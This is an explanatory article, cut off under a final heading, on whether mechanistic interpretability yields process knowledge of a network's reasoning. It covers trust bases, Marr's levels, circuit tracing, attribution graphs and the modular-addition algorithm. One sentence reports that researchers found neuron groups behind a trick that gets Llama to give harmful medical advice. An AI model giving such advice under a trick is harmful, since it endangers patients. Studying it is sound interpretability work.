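# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Give Process Knowledge of a Neural Network's Reasoning?

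## What would it mean to know how a network works well enough to trust it?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and interactions that cause its behavior. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and much medical and scientific software. Unlike ordinary programs, they follow steps that no person wrote. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the work as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. According to the survey, the main purpose is to make AI safer and to foster trust in it.

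Most people trust an elevator because elevators rarely fail. An elevator engineer may instead trust it because they know how the brakes work and think they are right for the job. Neural networks now have long track records, but it is less clear whether anyone can know their workings well enough to judge them as the engineer judges the brakes. The answer depends a good deal on what "well enough" means.

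### Performance, process and purpose

The usual starting point is Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which grew out of research on how pilots and plant operators supervise machines. Lee and See wanted to explain why people rely on automation when they should not and reject it when it would help. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They advise designers to aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, which may mean less trust than people now have.

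Three kinds of information can support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to get operators what they want. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. Process is how it operates, and Lee and See define it as "the degree to which the automation's algorithms are appropriate for the situation" and can achieve the operator's goals. This definition concerns how well an algorithm suits a situation and a goal, so understanding the algorithm isn't always a reason to trust it more. If someone understands an algorithm perfectly and concludes that it is wrong for the job, that knowledge should lower their trust.

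Some evidence suggests that people keep these kinds of information apart. Lee and See describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a pasteurization system and rated their trust in it on separate scales. Changes in how well the system ran affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. Other experiments in the review found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. That seems sensible, since an operator who knows how a machine goes wrong can work around the fault.

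People also reason from one basis to another. They can estimate a system's performance from an understanding of its process, which makes the process worth understanding because a performance record covers only situations that have already come up. They also guess at the process from watching the performance, which is riskier. A pilot who has watched an autopilot hold steady for a year may feel sure of how it works without knowing. The pilot's trust has a process basis, in Lee and See's sense, because it rests on a belief about how the system works. But the pilot lacks process knowledge, meaning knowledge of the workings that is good enough to judge whether the algorithm suits the goal and the situation.

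Good results don't always bring trust, either. *A-SAW* (2026), which presents an AI workflow for designing software architecture, reports that measured quality was near the maximum but trust was not correspondingly high, and uses the same three bases to explain the gap.

### A thermostat in the sun

A hallway thermostat, for example, might switch the heating on when its sensor reads below 19 degrees Celsius and off when it reads above 21. That rule is short enough to print on the back. If the thermostat has run for ten winters without a fault, its owner could trust it on that record alone, and would do fine as long as nothing changed.

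Reading the rule gives the owner something extra. The rule compares the sensor's temperature with two limits, whereas the owner cares about the temperature of the room. In a shaded hallway these are the same for practical purposes, so the rule suits the goal. Now suppose the owner moves the thermostat to a wall that gets the sun, which warms the sensor to 9 degrees above the air around it. The heating will stay off until the room has cooled below 10 degrees, because only then does the sensor read below 19. It will switch off again at 12. The owner can work all of this out before anybody gets cold. (The problem is a real one: Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* warns that direct sunlight can cause false readings and make heating and cooling systems run when they need not.)

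On the day of the move, the thermostat's record is still perfect and its algorithm is the same. The situation has changed, but a person who knew only the record would have no reason to expect trouble.

### Algorithms and principles

Lee and See based their scheme on research about trust between people. Mayer and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that people trust one another on the basis of ability, integrity and benevolence, where integrity means sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Lee and See match process with integrity, which gives "process" two meanings. It covers a machine's algorithms and whether the operator can understand them, but also whether a person acts consistently on acceptable principles.

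The human meaning doesn't matter for a thermostat, since nobody asks whether a thermostat is honest. Lee and See caution that automation lacks intentions of its own, though they raise this difficulty mainly for purpose, where trust between people depends on things like loyalty. The human meaning is harder to set aside for an AI system that writes arguments and acts on someone's behalf. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, points out that an agent may produce good output without respecting the limits of what the user authorized, or the reverse. It classes the quality of the output as ability and respect for the limits as integrity.

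*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) later drew the same distinction more formally. It separates extrinsic trust, which comes from a system's behavior under evaluation, from intrinsic trust, which comes from its reasoning process. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning process and that this process match what the user already regards as acceptable reasoning. The paper gives the example of a doctor, whom patients may trust for a long history of correct diagnoses or for citing respectable studies in support of a claim.

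Their other illustration of intrinsic trust is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a user can follow from top to bottom. It differs from the doctor example because a user who reads the tree is reading an algorithm, while the doctor cites considerations in favor of a diagnosis, which nobody takes for a description of what went on in the doctor's brain. A researcher who uncovers the algorithm inside a network has answered the question that Lee and See ask of machines. Someone who wants to know whether the system acts on acceptable principles may reply that a mechanism, however accurate, is the wrong sort of answer. Whether they are right depends partly on what philosophers take a reason to be, and the later dispute over mechanisms and reasons began with this disagreement.

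### What is inside a network

Lee and See observed that good performance sometimes requires algorithms so complex that people can hardly understand them, and they suggested that simpler, less capable automation might sometimes be better. Neural networks are an extreme case. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) accepts that intrinsic trust is possible for a decision tree but calls it very hard for neural networks, because their size can obscure the decision process, and so it turns to extrinsic trust instead. Size is only one of the obstacles to intrinsic trust in neural networks.

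A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for those inputs. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next.

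Engineers choose this layout, but training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. A training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. By the end the network may play Go at a superhuman level, though nobody has decided what procedure it should use to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." An engineer who wants to explain the elevator's brakes can look up the drawings, but there are no such drawings for the procedure a network has learned.

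Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the earlier tokens and copies information mostly from those with high scores. In "John lost his keys, so he," attention might carry information about John to the position of "he." The model uses the final list of numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token.

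Interpretability researchers look for features, which are units or directions in a network's activations that stand for something a person can name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve. A direction is a fixed pattern across neurons, such as one neuron up, another up by half as much, and a third down. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network spreads each concept over many neurons, which lets it store more concepts than it has neurons. Geometry allows this because a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with one another slightly, but the interference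 is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behavior. If the network is a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, a circuit is some of those nodes and edges. In the vision model, for example, the curve detector feeds later neurons that represent more complex shapes. Researchers now also draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another while a model produced a single output.

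### Goal, algorithm and hardware

People who hold a copy of a network can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the position of a physicist who knows all the particles and forces of the universe and can move each atom at will. Yet people with this access still do not, in general, know how the network does what it does.

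David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, supplied the standard vocabulary for this gap in a 1982 book. His computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In a cash register, one of Marr's examples, the goal comes from the theory of addition, the algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9, and the implementation is wires and transistors (University of Edinburgh, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*). One algorithm can have very different implementations, such as Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand (*From cacophony to hierarchy*, 2026). Marr had earlier counted four levels, with the physical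 side split in two, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976).

Researchers disagree about where interpretability belongs on this scale. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put neurons, circuits and most of the field's tools at the implementation level, alongside the study of neural circuits in animals. They look for algorithms mainly in a model's behavior, such as its pattern of errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications and the chips at the implementation level, and say the explanations they want from interpretability belong higher up. Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so the disagreement may be partly about labels. Still, it means that readers have to examine each account of a "circuit" to see whether the researcher has found an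 algorithm or a set of parts.

### Four conditions for process knowledge

Lee and See advise designers to show operators an algorithm's intermediate results, or to simplify the algorithm. Both suggestions apply only when someone already has the algorithm, so they provide no test for an account that researchers have pieced together from a trained network. This reference adapts its reading of their definition to that case and sets four conditions. An account counts as process knowledge if it is faithful, is complete enough, describes an algorithm and not only parts, and lets someone judge whether the network is fit for the goal and the situation.

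A faithful account of a network matches its computation as well as its outputs. A theory that a thermostat runs on a timer might fit a few weeks of regular weather but wrongly predict what the thermostat would do on a sunny wall. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match too. For each layer i, the values sᵢ that the explanation predicts should be close to the network's activations xᵢ, for inputs from a specified set D. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and relative to a set of inputs. If researchers have checked an account only on ordinary prompts, they can claim faithfulness only for those prompts.

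How much an account has to cover depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision," and they add that guarantees about a safety-critical system may demand more precision than monitoring or steering does. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a user who wants to be sure that a model makes no decision based on the number of commas in a text. Meeting even this modest-sounding demand from the inside requires an account with no large gaps, because the researcher has to show that no comma-counting mechanism affects the decision. Showing that the network contains such a mechanism only requires finding it once. Much of what people want to know about AI systems has this negative form, for instance that the system is not lying, and partial accounts are poorly suited to establishing it.

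A list of parts does not meet the demand for an algorithm. Somebody could list every component of the thermostat without mentioning that the device compares a reading with two limits. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that an explanation has to include how the parts are organized, because the same parts produce different results when put together differently. Their example is a pattern from gene regulation in which X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X. Computer models showed that, under a broad range of conditions, this pattern can act as a switch that needs a high input to turn on and turns off only after the input has dropped well below that level. Knowing the pattern is enough to know this, whatever X and Y are. Identifying the algorithm is not enough either, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which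 requires a satisfactory mechanistic explanation to include both a "what," the algorithm, and a "where," its place in the network's computation.

None of this requires the network's procedure to be good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that models may have memorized some answers or use collections of faulty heuristics, which are rules that give the right answer in many cases but aren't a general method. With an accurate account of a bad heuristic, a user can still know when to stop relying on the system.

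Judging fitness takes knowledge of the world outside the machine, as when the thermostat's owner had to know about the sun. Bechtel and Shagrir show this with the brain circuit that helps position the eyes. The circuit converts signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position by mathematical integration, which adds up velocity over time. Integration is right for the task because a real eye's position is related to its velocity in the same way. A circuit that factorized numbers would send the eyes to the wrong place. Someone who looked only at the neurons could not tell that integration was the right operation.

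Language models add a complication because they are trained to predict the next token, which is usually not the user's goal. In work from 2024 that Ku and colleagues describe, McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models would therefore do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. They asked GPT-4, by now an old model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in writing. Whatever procedure GPT-4 followed was poorly suited to counting. McCoy and colleagues showed this without examining the network's internals, so interpretability is not the only way to expose a bad fit. However, they did not identify the procedure, which left open what other weaknesses it might have.

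Finally, someone has to judge the network's reasoning. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues observe that a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model for an expert task, however simple the model, because the layperson does not know what good reasoning about that task looks like. Experts can examine the model on other people's behalf, but those people then have extrinsic trust. If a patient hears that specialists have studied a diagnostic network and found its method sound, the patient is relying on the specialists.

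## How do researchers trace a mechanism inside a network?

A recording of a network's activations shows which units were active while it produced an answer, but some of those units may not have affected the answer. To find out which ones mattered, researchers change an activation, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, guess what each part does, test the guesses on the network, and start again with different parts or guesses when a test fails.

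### Switching parts off and swapping them

Ablation means switching off part of a network, and the result can depend on what value replaces that part's normal activation. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.8 and 5.2 whatever the input. Later layers may depend on that steady value of about 5, so setting the neuron to zero could ruin the output even if the small variations carry no useful information. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the neuron to its average over a collection of inputs, which removes the variation but keeps the steady value.

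In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and paste an activation from one run into the other. Suppose a network continues one sentence with "Mary" and a similar one with "Anna." If pasting a single activation from the second run into the first changes the output from "Mary" to "Anna," that activation probably carried the name.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used both techniques in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which became a standard case for circuit research. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). The model had to complete texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary."

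Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model and task, probably because its measure requires the right name to outscore every other word, not just the wrong name.

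For comparison, Wang and colleagues generated sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to." No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. The average activation over such sentences still reflects that names are present, but not which name is repeated.

Wang and colleagues then worked backward from the output. They ran the model on the Mary and John sentence and, for one head at a time, replaced what the head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent on the three-name sentence. This variant, which they call path patching, changes only chosen routes out of a head, so it separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Three heads strongly supported the right answer. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to, so the researchers called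 them name movers.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John," the researchers patched again, this time along the routes that affect the name movers' attention. They found four heads that steer it away from "John." Those four receive input from other heads that detect a repeated name and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Together the heads carry out a short algorithm: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

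The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Because a head can matter at one word and not at another, Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a position, and the circuit makes up 1.1% of these. When they mean-ablated all the other pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure. However, they didn't ablate the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. The model could not do the task at all without the MLP layers after the first one, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

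Surprisingly, the logit difference dropped by only 5% when the researchers knocked out the name movers, because other heads took over the copying. Anyone who had started with that ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Ablation shows how a network performs without a part, which isn't always a good guide to what the part does when it is present.

The backup heads also suggest that a circuit can reproduce a behavior without containing everything the model uses for it. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the damage. The damage was similar when they removed random sets of heads. They then searched for the sets that produced the largest gap and found some where it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails this test.

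Even so, the account helped predict where the model would make mistakes. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit.

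### Learning better parts

Wang and colleagues had to pick a behavior in advance, write matched sentences for it, and test their ideas head by head. They also worked with large components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that such components play many unrelated roles across ordinary text, so a role found on one task may be only a fraction of what a component does. Single neurons are smaller but often play just as many unrelated roles, possibly because of superposition. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and elsewhere therefore began training a second network to find better components.

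One such network is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one place in the model, say 1,000 numbers, and rewrites them using a much larger dictionary of features, say 50,000. It computes an activation for each feature, and most of these are zero on any given input. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to approximate the original numbers.

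Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original numbers and the approximation, and the sparsity loss is, roughly, a fixed penalty for each active feature. Suppose the autoencoder can approximate some activations using 50 features with a reconstruction loss of 10, or using 200 features with a loss of 6. With a penalty of 0.01 per feature, the totals are 10.5 and 8, so training favors 200 features. With a penalty of 0.1, the totals are 15 and 26, so it favors 50. Researchers choose the penalty, so the dictionary they get depends partly on their choice. Neither loss measures whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that sparse features will match concepts people recognize, since any one text involves only a few of the concepts a model has, but they have to inspect the features afterward to check.

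An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the next layer computes with them. A transcoder has a similar design and the same two kinds of loss, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. If it succeeds, its features can replace the layer's neurons, and researchers can follow a computation from feature to feature.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. If yₘ is the true output of MLP layer m and ŷₘ is the transcoder's estimate, the losses are

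reconstruction loss = Σₘ ‖ŷₘ − yₘ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the overall size of its output weights, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Without ‖Wᵢ‖, training could shrink every activation to almost nothing and make up for it with huge output weights.

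The cross-layer design makes the resulting accounts shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed it into features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it misrepresents the model if the model actually passes the information along in stages.

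The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model in early 2025, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Transcoders of this kind take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, an AI chip.

### A replacement model for one prompt

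Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's estimates for the MLP outputs, so the model computes with features instead of neurons. It keeps the original attention layers. However, small errors in one layer carry over to the next, and the best replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

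To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add back the reconstruction error, which is whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each token draws on earlier tokens in the same proportions as in the original run, and the factors by which the network rescales its residual stream. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two compute it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, the simplest kind of which is a straight line that touches a curve at one point and may diverge from it everywhere else.

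After freezing, the direct connections from one feature to a later one involve only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. If a feature's activation doubles, its direct effect on each later feature's input doubles too, and researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed.

### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most probable outputs. An arrow from a source feature s to a later feature t has the weight

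A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the routes from s to t that do not pass through another feature. The arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total exceeds a threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1. A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0 to its input. A "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and an error node subtracts 0.2. The total is 2.4, so the "Texas" feature is active. Without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be 0.4 and the "Texas" feature would be inactive.

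Real graphs have many more arrows. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N," which it completed with "DAG." One feature in the graph promotes tokens that contain "DA." Its largest inputs come from a feature for "digital" (0.098) and one for "analytics" (0.083). The next largest (0.071) comes from an error node, which nobody can interpret.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, these graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. That would be a serious omission for the Mary and John sentence, where four of the heads matter because they change where other heads attend. (Later methods break down the attention scores as well.)

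Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the arrows' signs and rescales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the arrows along it. If "Texas" supplied 60% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplied half of the input to the output "Austin," the path would have a strength of 0.3. The program adds up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the output to get that node's influence. In matrix form, with A as the table of rescaled arrows, the sum is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The program keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one arrow in 500.

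Researchers do most of the remaining work by hand. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens it makes more likely. One feature in the acronym graph is active on several tokens, but "dag" comes next in every example, so they label it "say dag." They then group features that play the same role in the prompt. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so researchers combine the three into one box in the diagram.

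Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed. They also report many labeling mistakes on features for arithmetic, where they could check their labels against every possible input, and suspect that they do worse on less clear-cut subjects. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that the work takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

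### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's introductory example, the model continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" with 98% probability. A person who didn't have the answer ready might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could produce the same output either by doing something similar or by using a link from Dallas to Austin that it memorized during training.

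In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found several features that respond to Texas in various contexts but aren't specific to Dallas or Austin, and they grouped them as "Texas." Their "capital" group includes features that respond to words for "capital" in several languages. They also formed a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals, and a "say Austin" group. Some of the grouping took judgment. For example, one feature responds to various landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in the "say Austin" group because its main effect on this prompt is to promote "Austin."

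The arrows between the groups form two strands. In one, "Dallas," with some help from "state," activates "Texas," and in the other, "capital" activates "say a capital." "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of "Austin," partly directly and partly through "say Austin." Alongside this two-step route, the graph has a shortcut, an arrow from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin" that skips "Texas."

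The account so far describes only the replacement model. After fixing their labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model to see whether it works the same way. They held the features of one group at minus twice their normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. Suppressing "Dallas" shut down "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital," and the model named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital," the model's answers were no longer capitals.

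Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the intermediate step. The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas gave a matching graph, with "California" features where the "Texas" ones had been. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts.

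| Features that replaced "Texas" | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the model's answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism that was active on the Dallas prompt.

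A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not explain these answers. The swaps are good evidence that the model represents the place at an intermediate step and that later steps use this representation to produce a capital. They are weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that step and how much on the memorized link. Holding the "Texas" features at minus twice their normal activation not only switches them off but also pushes the model away from "Austin." Ameisen and colleagues say that they often need such strong interventions to change an output, and suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only incompletely.

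Some of the changes inside the model are also less informative than they look, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs at fixed values over a range of layers. Within that range, a feature's direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem. They also describe the Dallas prompt and their other examples as success cases, so a typical prompt may not give such a clear picture.

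### Neurons and automatic labels

Researchers outside Anthropic can now do this kind of work more easily. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding, viewing and testing feature circuits. These tasks had required tools from several libraries.

Researchers may also be able to trace some circuits without a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. On a subject-verb agreement test, a circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behavior. On questions like the Dallas one, they found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the answer by intervening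 on those neurons. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Because a different team found the same two steps in a different model, using neurons instead of transcoder features, the steps are less likely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the network itself, so using them requires no reconstruction that could go wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to transcoder features, but their comparison included how easy the parts are to interpret, and a circuit with few parts can still be hard to interpret.

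Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, have tried to automate the reading of these graphs. For each neuron in a graph, their system computes how strongly each prompt token drove the neuron and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each candidate answer. It groups neurons that are alike in both respects, which helps to separate neurons that promote "Austin" from those that suppress it. One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from a description alone. A description scores higher when the predictions are closer to the real numbers.

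The researchers tested the system on the state capitals task, using eight groups such as "Dallas," "Texas" and "say a capital." Human and automatic descriptions were about equally good at predicting which tokens drive a group, with average correlations of about 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic descriptions were better at predicting a group's effect on the answer, scoring 0.81 against 0.65. The test may favor the automatic descriptions somewhat, because the score depends on what a language model can predict from a description, and people usually write short labels for other people. The system also found groups of neurons behind a trick that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model through those groups.

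The groups are not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.07 when the system sorted the neurons into 16 groups and 0.19 when it sorted them into 64. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups by hand. A diagram with separate groups for "Dallas," "Texas" and "Austin" may therefore show sharper boundaries than the network has.

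## Are the mechanisms found so far algorithms suited to the task?

An accurate account of a circuit can describe a good method or a bad one. Similarly, the thermostat on the sunny wall followed its rule exactly, but the rule didn't suit that location. The mechanisms traced so far range from a procedure that can be proved correct to a crude proxy for what the user wants. Those for doing arithmetic and writing poetry fall in between.

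### Adding on a circle

The clearest algorithm comes from a tiny network with an artificial task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 113. People do the same with hours, modulo 12, when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon had those right and did poorly on the rest, but after around 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to almost 100%. (Researchers call a late jump of this kind grokking.)

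The network could not have memorized pairs it never saw, so it must have learned some method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out which. It places every number on a circle and adds by rotation. In fact it uses five circles, which differ in how far apart they put neighboring numbers. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so on circle 14 each number is 14/113 of a full turn beyond the one before. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines the angles of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

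cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

It then gives each candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, a score that depends on how closely the angle of c matches the angle of a + b:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Here k runs over 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the frequencies this network happened to learn, and αₖ is the weight of each. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. All five cosines reach 1 together if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, if c is the right answer.

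For example, the ordinary sum of 70 and 60 is 130, and 130 − 113 = 17. With all the weights set to 1 for simplicity, four of the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
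| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The number 25 scores 0.998 on circle 14, so that circle alone can hardly separate it from 17, but circle 35 separates them easily. After the right answer, 33 and 1 have the highest totals, but these are only about half as large.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

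This is an algorithm in the full sense, and it suits the task. The trigonometry guarantees the right answer for every pair, including pairs nobody has tested. But anyone who doubted the network could check all 12,769 pairs, so process knowledge isn't really needed here. The algorithm also suits only that task. An accountant who adds 70 and 60 wants 130, and the same steps, executed correctly, would give the wrong answer.

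### Clocks and pizzas

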